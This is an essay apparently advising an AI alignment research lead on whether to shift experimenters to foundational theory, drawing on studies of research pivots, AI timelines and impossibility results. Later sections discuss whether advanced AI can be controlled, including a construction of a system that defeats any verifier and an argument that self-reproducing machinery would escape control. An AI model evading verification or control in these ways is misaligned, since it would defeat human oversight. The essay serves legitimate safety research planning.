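A good experimenter may be a mediocre theorist. *The pivot penalty in research* (Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined 25.8 million scientific papers to see what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work.

They measured the size of a move by comparing the journals a researcher cites. For each new paper, they counted the references to each journal and did the same for the author's earlier papers. They treated the two sets of counts as vectors, **r** for the new paper and **R** for the earlier work, and defined the pivot as one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

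pivot = 1 − (**r** · **R**) / (|**r**| |**R**|)

The result is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite journal A 60 times and journal B 80 times, and her new paper cites A 8 times and journal C 6 times. Only A appears in both, so the top of the fraction is 60 × 8 = 480. The lengths of the two vectors are 100 and 10, so the fraction is 480/1,000, or 0.48, and her pivot is 0.52.

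Hill and colleagues then counted hits, which they defined as papers among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year. Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent among those furthest from it.

Part of that gap arises because scientists whose research is going badly have more reason to try something new, and their next paper might have attracted few citations in any field. Hill and colleagues allowed for this by comparing papers by the same researcher, and found that the penalty became smaller but did not disappear. This comparison is more useful to the lead, who has particular people in mind. The ratio of 2.2 to 7.4 would exaggerate the damage if the lead took it to mean that anyone who moves will be only 30 per cent as effective.

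Even the same researcher may change direction at a bad time, such as after running out of ideas, so Hill and colleagues also studied events that forced or encouraged people to move. Some researchers had built on papers that journals later retracted, which pushed them towards other topics for reasons that had little to do with their ability. The further they moved, the less impact their work had. The COVID-19 pandemic also drew in scientists from many fields. Papers about COVID attracted a lot of attention, but those by scientists who had moved further from their earlier work did worse than those by scientists who had worked on nearby topics. A funder who asks experimenters to work on an urgent question about foundations similarly draws them away from their usual work.

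The penalty appeared at every career stage and among both more and less productive researchers, so the lead can't assume senior people are exempt. It also appeared under different patterns of collaboration, which suggests that pairing a newcomer with an experienced theorist won't remove it. The penalty has grown over the past five decades.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data and the broad applicability of the measure, but thought the paper had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want to publish might explain some of the effect, and questioned measuring distance by journals rather than fields. Someone can change journals without changing subject much, or start work on a very different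 problem while citing the same journals.

That last concern is serious for alignment, where researchers publish many ideas on forums and never send them to a journal. But the lead can adapt the method by comparing reading lists instead. If a test designer checks whether anyone could certify a model as safe, she will already know most of what she needs to read, apart from some complexity theory. If she sets out to build a general theory of agents, she may have to learn decision theory and parts of economics before she can tell a new result from an old one. The check is a small pivot compared with building the theory, so the study gives the lead much more reason to worry about the theory.

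### What citation counts miss

Hill and colleagues measured impact mainly by citations, which may be a poor guide to the value of foundational work. Suppose researchers prove that a popular plan for certifying models can't succeed. The main benefit is the years that other people save by not pursuing it. But if everyone abandons the plan, few people will write papers that cite the proof.

A paper can also succeed with a small audience if it reaches the right people. If ARC develops an estimator that predicts catastrophic failures, and every leading developer uses it, the paper describing it will have been a success even with forty citations. A newcomer's paper may attract little attention because nobody in the new field knows its author, even if the work is as good as an insider's. These problems with counting citations would make the true penalty smaller than the measured one.

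Citations can also overrate a paper, because researchers may go on citing an elegant mistake for years if they can't test a conceptual argument by experiment. And the case for moving a top researcher depends on a breakthrough far rarer than a paper in the top 5 per cent. Someone who arrives from another field may have a lower hit rate and still be more likely to find the one idea that insiders have missed.

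The lead can therefore rely more on the direction of the result than on its size. People who move far from their previous research will probably do worse work than before, at least at first. The lead has to judge person by person whether they will be 10 or 50 per cent worse at the foundations of alignment, perhaps after giving each candidate a few weeks on a small foundational question.

### What it takes to persuade someone to move

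Scientists are reluctant to change direction even for money, so they seem to know that they lose something by doing it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how they responded to requests for applications from the US National Institutes of Health, in which the agency chooses a medical research topic, sets aside money and invites proposals. Because each topic is closer to some scientists' earlier work than to others', Myers could compare how the chance of applying changed with the similarity of the topic and with the amount of money on offer. He also used models that allowed for differences between scientists and for competition, since some may not apply for a grant if they expect too many rivals.

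Money made scientists more likely to apply, but the similarity of their existing work to the topic mattered far more. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Myers's study, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So scientists whose work was closer to the topic than most still responded very little compared with those already working on almost the same thing. Myers concluded that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly takes substantial funding in expectation. Most offers persuade nobody, so a funder has to make many of them or make them large.

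Unlike a funding agency, the lead can tell people to move. But that doesn't remove their reluctance, and someone who dislikes the new subject can leave for one of the many organisations that are short of staff. Reluctance can also be useful information, because a researcher who turns down a theory project may know that she would be bad at it, though she may instead be protecting a comfortable position.

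Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and concluded that more productive scientists pursued the targeted ones, which may more than offset the extra cost. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, because Hill and colleagues compared what researchers produced after longer and shorter moves, while Myers looked at which scientists applied when a funder offered money for a specific topic. A good scientist may do less well after a move than before but still do better than whoever else would have taken the grant.

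This suggests that the lead should describe the foundational question, offer secure funding and see who volunteers, starting with people whose current work is closest to the question. But the best volunteers may be the people whose experiments the team most needs.

### Adding up the loss

The lead can now estimate roughly how much direct work the team would lose by moving. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the funder wants all ten people to work on foundations for one year and then return to their experiments. The team loses 10 researcher-years of direct work that year. After returning, they spend three months at half their usual output while they catch up with new models and tools. That loses another 10 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25 researcher-years, for a total of 11.25.

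Other people would have done some of this work anyway. If they would do 40 per cent of it, the field loses the other 60 per cent, or 11.25 × 0.6 = 6.75 researcher-years. The 40 per cent must be net of any work those people would drop to make room.

The average hides a large difference between people. Suppose that nobody would replace the work of the two top researchers, as Soares would expect, and that others would do half the work of the remaining eight. The share of work replaced would still average 40 per cent across the ten. The two top researchers would account for 2 × 1.125 = 2.25 of the lost researcher-years, and the other eight for 8 × 1.125 × 0.5 = 4.5. So a fifth of the people would account for a third of the loss, even if a year of a top researcher's work is worth no more than a year of anyone else's. If it is worth more, their share is larger.

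The loss depends much more on how much of the work others would do than on how long the ten take to catch up. If the ten needed six months at half output instead of three, the loss would rise from 6.75 to 7.5 researcher-years. If others would do only 10 per cent of the work instead of 40, the loss would be about 10.1, and if they would do 70 per cent, it would be about 3.4. The lead should therefore spend an afternoon asking other teams what they plan to build over the next year, rather than trying to predict how long people will need to catch up.

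If three people moved for a year, the team would lose about 2 researcher-years at the same average rate. The loss might be smaller, because the seven who stay know the work and can keep the most valuable parts going. If all ten leave together, nobody on the team will be left to answer questions about how a monitor works, and outsiders will find it harder to continue any of the work.

The pivot penalty lowers what the ten achieve on foundations, so it should be counted as a reduction in the benefit that the lead will eventually compare with the 6.75. In the earlier chain of four conditions, it makes these particular people less likely to find the theory. A lead who also added it to the lost experiments would count it twice. The small exception is that people who have spent a year on theory have to pivot back, and this calculation allows for that with the three months at half output.

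### The people who would have been trained

The 6.75 also leaves out newcomers who would have learned from the ten. MATS, a mentoring programme, had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors in its summer 2024 cohort, or a little over two fellows per mentor, according to its profile page *Satvik Golechha*. If one mentor withdraws and nobody steps in, about two people per cohort lose that mentoring. Some of them would have found another mentor or left the field anyway. But research taste is hard to learn from papers, and a newcomer who spends the ten-week research phase watching a top researcher reject bad ideas may learn something a weaker mentor couldn't teach.

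This loss takes years to appear, because a fellow who misses out this summer might not have led a project until 2029 or later. It therefore matters less if the critical decisions about AI will come before then than if the field still has a decade to prepare.

The lead can use fellowship listings to find out which skills newcomers could still learn if a researcher stopped mentoring. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorts the publicly listed projects and mentors of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on where the field should train its next researchers. If six other mentors offer projects on monitors, newcomers can still learn to build them after one of the lead's researchers stops teaching, but if that researcher is the only mentor who teaches people to test models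 for deception, that training ends.

She could take fellows with her and teach them theory instead. This might counter the drift towards tractable problems that Wentworth describes among newcomers, because someone who starts on a hard problem beside an experienced researcher may be less likely to give up. But in her first year she would be learning the subject too, and her fellows might do better with someone who has already spent several years working on it and making mistakes.

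## What delay costs and when foundational work has to start

Moving all ten people for a year would remove an estimated 6.75 researcher-years of direct work. That estimate counts every year equally, but the value of research depends on when it is done. A test for deception is much more useful the month before a developer releases a dangerous model than the month after, and a theory of alignment is of little use once the systems that needed it are already running.

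### Three costs of delay

Suppose the three people who build monitors move to theory in January 2027. They had planned to finish a new monitor in March, but a colleague now finishes it in September. If developers use it as soon as it's ready, they lose six months of its protection, and this direct loss doesn't grow after that.

The loss is worse if the developer replaces the model in August, because a monitor that the team designed for that model and finished in September protects nobody unless someone can adapt it to the next model. The faster developers replace their models, the more often late results are useless.

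Keeping the three people on monitors is also risky, because they may start the theory too late to finish it by the deadline. The *deadline* is the date when developers build the first systems that people can't control without a theory. If the theory takes three years and the lead waits until two years before the deadline, the programme will fail unless extra people can shorten the work.

### Which work should come early

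In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord examined when work on threats to humanity's survival does the most good. He described one effect that favours working later and four that favour working sooner.

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will matter. Ord imagined a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another risk mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

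Nearsightedness counts mostly against early direct work, because experiments depend on the models of the day. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that researchers who experiment on the wrong architecture may learn little about the first superintelligence, and that they can be more confident of their choice as its arrival gets closer. A general theory of learning might still apply after a change of architecture that makes a monitor useless. But theorists can be nearsighted too, if they spend years on a kind of agent that nobody builds.

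*Course setting* means working out whether a field is going in the right direction, and it should come early because every later year benefits. This is the best argument for premise checks. If the lead's three test designers are pursuing a guarantee that nobody can give, finding out now rather than in two years takes 12 person-weeks of checking and saves six researcher-years.

*Self-improvement* covers training, better organisation and anything else that makes people more capable for a long time with little upkeep. It is also best done early, and it matters more for foundational work because experimenters who move to it have to learn a new subject. Six months of study would take a quarter of the time before a deadline two years away, but a thirtieth if the deadline were fifteen years away.

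*Growth* is work that increases the labour available later, such as fundraising or recruiting. Ord suggested that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours later, although growth slows once the most interested people have joined. Theory may have more room to grow than experiments because so few people do it, but students take years to become useful. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's essay added that a movement needs real research to grow around, because talking about research attracts people who like to talk about it. So recruitment is not a reason to put off all direct work.

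*Serial depth* favours starting long research programmes early. A theorist often can't state the next problem before solving the current one, so part of the work has to be done in sequence. Suppose three people would take three years to finish a theory, and half of that time is sequential work that extra people can't speed up. Nine people could do the other half in six months, so tripling the staff would cut the total to two years. No number of people could cut it below eighteen months. If Soares is right that top researchers' efforts don't simply add together, extra people would save even less time.

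Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other effects. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he wasn't sure how the benefit of an early start compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that many scientific breakthroughs depend on what the mind does during sleep and breaks, which nothing speeds up, so AI might not remove the constraint.

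When Ord wrote the essay, the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of experts was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade and more research on specific risks after that. That decade has passed, and direct work has become more valuable because today's models are more likely to resemble the dangerous ones, while training and recruitment have fewer years to produce results. Checking premises is still urgent, since a mistaken assumption now misdirects more people than it would have in 2014. Whether theory-building is still worth starting depends on whether enough time remains for steps that must be done in sequence.

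### One programme and three deadlines

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a programme started today takes three years to produce a theory, and developers take another year to put it into practice. A theory in use before the deadline is worth 100 points, and one that arrives later is worth nothing. The chance that someone else would produce the theory in time is 10 per cent if the deadline is five years away and 60 per cent if it is fifteen years away.

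| Time to deadline | Result of starting today | Latest useful start | Value of starting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Two years too late | Two years ago | 0 |
| 5 years | In use for one year | One year from now | 90 |
| 15 years | In use for 11 years | 11 years from now | 40 |

The programme is worth most at the middle deadline. With a two-year deadline it can't finish, although some early results might still help. With a fifteen-year deadline the theory would be just as useful, but the lead has less reason to start today because others have time to do the work. The team would also be more likely to aim at the wrong systems, because it's harder to foresee which ones will matter. The argument for moving people now therefore depends heavily on the probability of a deadline roughly four to eight years away.

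The figure of 40 could be too low. First theories usually contain mistakes, and a theory that is ready eleven years early gives people time to find them and try again.

The lead might prefer to wait until AI systems can help more with theory. Suppose that in two years AI will double the theorists' speed. If the team waits until then to start, it will finish three and a half years from now. If the team starts today, it will have a year's work left after two years, which AI will cut to six months, so it will finish a year earlier. But waiting frees three researcher-years for experiments, because the three people spend a year and a half on theory instead of two and a half. If half of the work is serial and AI can't speed that half up, waiting delays the theory by more than a year.

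### How fast AI is advancing

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involved software. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, in the autumn of 2028.

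The exact horizon is uncertain, but that hardly affects the date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress.

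Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily with each doubling elsewhere, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent progress.

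A more serious objection is that benchmarks may exaggerate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by only about five doublings, or eighteen months. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay could last many years.

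AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

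The doubling is a rough estimate. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. The study also concerned mostly tasks with clear answers, so the lead can learn little from it about whether theory will speed up too. If AI speeds up model development more than theory, the deadline for a three-year programme will move closer, but the programme won't finish any sooner.

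Forecasts of AI automation still differ by more than a decade, partly because they are for different milestones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that puts 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

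The lead should be careful about changing plans after each new result. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she decided this was much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original prediction, although the new tasks make the two hard to compare. Other forecasts were too low. For example, Mowshowitz notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

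### Planning for many dates or for the earliest

Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) argued that people should neither bet on one date nor wait for the uncertainty to disappear, since it probably won't until it is too late to prepare. His median forecast was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gave an 80 per cent chance that it would take between 3 and 100 years.

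Even people with short timelines assign some probability to long ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 2030 as his median estimate for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

Ord applied his forecast to a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive before then, so the book would keep 80 per cent of the value it would have without that risk. The same calculation works for a theory that takes three years to develop and one to put into use. The figures below give the rough chance that the theory would be in use before the deadline if the programme succeeds on schedule.

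| Forecast | Start in January 2027 | Start in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 80% | 73% |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 37% |

The 73 per cent figure assumes that the risk rises steadily between Ord's five-year figure and his median. Waiting two years would reduce the programme's value by about a tenth on Ord's forecast and about a quarter on Kokotajlo's. So a lead who expects AI soon has less reason to start a theory programme, but if the programme is still worth doing, there is more reason to start it immediately.

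One reason to concentrate on the earliest dates is that one person can make a bigger difference there. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at early dates is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society will be least ready. Work on today's models may also remain useful if the deadline comes later, whereas an unfinished theory may be useless if the deadline comes early.

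Suppose a year of theory is worth 1 point if the programme finishes before the deadline and nothing otherwise. A year of direct work is worth 2 points if the deadline comes first, because few others will be prepared, and half a point if the programme finishes first. On Ord's odds, the programme has an 80% chance of finishing in time, so theory is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points and direct work is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. On Kokotajlo's odds, the chance is 50%, so theory is worth 0.5 points and direct work is worth 1.25.

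The result also depends on how much a finished theory would achieve. If a year of theory that finishes in time is worth 3 points, theory wins 2.4 to 0.8 on Ord's odds and 1.5 to 1.25 on Kokotajlo's. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best project takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. Which forecaster is right matters more to a lead who expects only a modest theory than to one with a realistic chance of a breakthrough.

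Ord gave his one-in-five estimate months before METR's November reports, so a lead who finds those reports convincing should raise that estimate. In July he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038, which he called the deadline for alignment, but that he couldn't rule out nine months. He recommended that people specialise, with some preparing for AI next year and others for AI after 2040, because it would be a mistake for everyone to make the same bet. A team of ten doesn't have to cover every date itself. If most other teams are preparing for the next two years, the lead's three people may add more by working on something that takes four years.

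Ord thinks that people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against short timelines and may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, though he admits it's hard to know everything they are doing. Longer timelines also favour ideas that don't depend on today's companies or technology. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, so a programme aimed at a deadline in the late 2030s shouldn't assume that they will still be the dominant design.

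### Whether a slowdown can buy the time

Slowing AI development would give theorists more time without speeding up their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

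*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

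The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and improve their methods during the six weeks, so the next model starts later but from a better design.

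Some readers doubted that the pause was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a public statement makes deception risky, because an employee could expose it. A third pointed out that, according to Amodei's essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the six weeks, since it both adds safety researchers and leaves fewer people working on capabilities.

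In 2022, McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence by about one percentage point, though he stressed that this was very uncertain. At that rate, a full six-week postponement would lower the risk by about 0.12 percentage points, and a postponement of two or three days would lower it by less than 0.01. A year of research may achieve more now because the field has grown.

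Waiting periods would gain more time than the pretraining delay. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company continued this as AI took over more of the research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei suggests that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

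Five months is about a seventh of a three-year theory programme. It would be enough time to finish a theory that was nearly complete, but not one the lead had put off for two years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The lead should therefore plan the theory programme without assuming a long slowdown, and treat any extra months as a margin for error.

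A short delay could still be enough for a premise check. If two people began a six-week check when a developer postponed pretraining, they could report before pretraining started, while the developer could still change how it trained the model.

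## Checking the premises before moving anyone

A six-week check by two people takes little enough time that the lead can run several before moving three people to theory for two years. The results might show that nobody needs to move, or that part of the team has been working towards something impossible.

### How to run a check

The lead first asks everyone on the team to finish the sentence "My work is useless if ...". Someone who trains models to admit their mistakes might write "the honesty disappears in stronger models". People often leave out their largest assumptions because all their colleagues share them, so the lead should also ask a sceptic from outside the team to read the answers and add to them.

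The lead then ranks the premises by a rough score, which is the chance that a premise is false multiplied by the number of people who would then have to change what they do. The figures below are invented.

| Premise | Chance it is false | People affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is solvable | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Tests can certify a model as safe | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Trained honesty carries over to stronger models | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
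| Monitors can see the misbehaviour that matters | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |

The score only gives an order for the checks. Whether a check is worth its 12 person-weeks also depends on how likely it is to change the estimate. For example, nobody can find out in six weeks whether trained honesty will persist in models that don't exist yet.

After setting the budget and the end date, the lead writes down what each possible finding would change. Suppose the premise is that alignment is solvable. If the checkers find a sound argument that nobody can control the first systems more capable than people, the team will stop its alignment work and look for ways to slow AI development. If they find only that certain guarantees are impossible, anyone aiming for one will get a new goal. If they find neither by the end date, everyone will carry on. The lead has to write these rules before the reading starts, because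 afterwards people tend to decide the result supports whatever they were already doing.

Finally, outsiders look for errors in the result. The checkers' own colleagues are poor judges of whether alignment is solvable, since their jobs depend on the answer being yes. A university complexity theorist has no such stake. The lead could offer a fee for finding the first serious error. Reviewers need to see the whole argument, because they can't check a conclusion without it.

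### Whether solvability should come first

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the field should have started by checking whether highly capable machines can be controlled. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he wrote that research on controlling them assumes the problem is solvable, but nobody has rigorously established that it is. He added that computer scientists normally show that a problem isn't in an unsolvable class before they invest in solving it.

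That advice is good when someone has stated the problem precisely. Nobody can prove anything about "control" until they have defined it, and Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related terms. So part of the work he wants done before the investment is itself foundational analysis.

He also quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a claim that safe AI is impossible covers every design anyone could think of, so a single working design would refute it. Yudkowsky thought people should study the problem in as much technical detail as they can before making such a claim. Yampolskiy agrees that study is needed, but concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

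Yampolskiy's conclusion concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He chose it because a solution there would also cover easier cases, but those may be solvable even if the hardest one isn't. He grants that programmers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. The systems the lead worries about lie somewhere between that program and his superintelligence. The lead also has to compare alignment work with what would happen without it, because reducing the chance of extinction from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would be a large improvement, even though 2 per cent is still terrible.

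In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen (2023) turned the same concern into a proposal for funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had bet tens of millions of dollars on technical research that assumed a solution exists. Ellen suggested that before spending hundreds of millions more, it could hedge by spending "a few million" to investigate whether no solution exists.

To investigate, researchers would define "control", "general AI" and "stay safe", set out the rules that any such physical system must obey, and then work out from those rules whether control and safety contradict each other. Ellen pointed out that clever people had pursued impossible goals before, such as perpetual motion machines. David Hilbert was still promising secure foundations for mathematics after Kurt Gödel had proved the first of the theorems that ruled them out. But Ellen acknowledged that flying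 machines once seemed impossible, so we can't tell from history whether alignment is possible.

Funders can accept this proposal even if they expect the investigation to find nothing. The investigation would cost little compared with the research they plan to fund, and a sound proof of impossibility would save them all the money they were about to spend on that research. The proposal's weak point is how the problem is defined. If the investigators prove that one version of the problem has no solution while the funder is paying for work on another, the proof will be of little use to the funder.

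### What the impossibility results prove

Mathematicians have settled one version of the problem. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can correctly classify every AI system as "aligned" or "misaligned" by examining its code. If such a verifier existed, an opponent could build a system that runs a copy of the verifier on the system's own code. The system would misbehave on at least one input if the answer was "aligned" and behave perfectly if it was "misaligned", so the verifier would be wrong either way.

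The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

The proof rules out a verifier that judges every program correctly, because one program is enough to defeat it. It doesn't show that the model on a developer's server is such a program. A verifier that doesn't have to decide every case could still judge many systems correctly and return "unknown" for the rest. Programmers already use similar tools, such as type checkers, which reject some harmless programs so that they can reliably catch certain errors in others.

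*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. But the same theorems apply to Python programs, and millions of those do what their authors expect. A particular program can be predictable even if no method can predict every program in its class.

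Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts already proved safe, using only operations that preserve the proof, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. They also note that an ordinary neural network always stops after a fixed amount of computation, so someone could in principle check all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. Even for inputs of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, there are too many to check in practice, at about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

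They suggest an easier method: run a second program, a judge, on every output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that users only see outputs the judge accepts, provided that both programs always stop. In their example, the network outputs a confidence score for whether a picture shows a cat, and the judge only checks that this number is between 0 and 1. Nobody knows how to write a judge that recognises every piece of advice that will eventually hurt someone, so writing the judge would require solving much of the alignment problem.

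Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that someone could check any one fixed, finite system, but uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems. Even for one system, the task can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If some of these problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists assume, then no verifier can always give an answer, always be right and always finish quickly.

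Gumbau Mezquita illustrates hardness with chess, which has roughly 10^44 positions. Perfect play exists, but nobody can compute it for the whole game. Restricting the problem can help a great deal, and programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. Similarly, engineers routinely use model checking on chip designs, although one standard form of it is PSPACE-complete. They can do this because PSPACE-completeness describes the designs that are hardest to check, and they choose designs that they can check.

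His most interesting result is that no general algorithm can decide whether a system that rewrites itself, even if it is safe today, will still be safe after its next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a rewriting process that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. For example, a program might answer customers' questions from a list of approved replies, and each night rewrite its rules for choosing among them. Its behaviour might change every day for years, but if the rewriting can't change the list, anyone can prove that the program will never give an unapproved reply. Gumbau Mezquita would classify this program as narrow AI because it can't rewrite itself without limits. The disagreement is about whether developers can build something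 very capable within such limits, which is an engineering question that no theorem has settled. Gumbau Mezquita also says that his results don't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

The checkers can sort the promises that people make about AI systems as follows.

| Promise | Can anyone keep it? |
|---|---|
| A procedure that judges every possible AI system correctly | No |
| A verdict on one fixed network that covers every input | In principle, but often not in any practical amount of time |
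| A proof about a system built from parts already proved safe | Yes, for the property that the proof covers |
| An estimated failure rate on a known range of tasks | Yes, but it may not apply to new tasks |

A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output falls in the second row. If developers turn it into an agent that keeps unlimited notes and writes its own tools, it behaves more like a general-purpose computer, and a conclusion about the original network no longer applies to what the agent will do.

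### Whether evolution would defeat any control

Ellen relies partly on these theorems, but his main argument, which he credits to the systems theorist Forrest Landry, is about AI that can maintain and reproduce its own hardware without people.

Such a system would consist of a huge, changing population of parts. Each part affects its surroundings in countless ways, and a control system can detect and correct only a few of them. Some uncorrected effects will happen to help the parts survive or multiply, so those parts become more common. Hardware also needs different conditions from people. Making chips, for example, requires melting silicon at over 1,400°C. Ellen concludes that over time the machinery would change the planet to suit itself, until people could no longer live there. He calls this *substrate-needs convergence*, and it doesn't require any AI to want power or plan.

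One commenter found this a valuable way to look at the risk but denied that it was a logical proof. The commenter argued that machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with people, and that designers could deliberately give an AI the restraint that evolution gave human children. People also resist incentives for generations; most Hindus in India, for example, have never accepted eating cows, though they could. The commenter thought Ellen had at best shown that alignment is unsolvable in practice.

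Ellen replied that analogies with people don't carry over to machinery that doesn't depend on people to survive. Even if some machines left for other planets, he argued, evolution would favour the ones that stayed, because leaving uses up resources. He added that if alignment were unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He asked the commenter to go through the argument step by step and say which premise was unsound.

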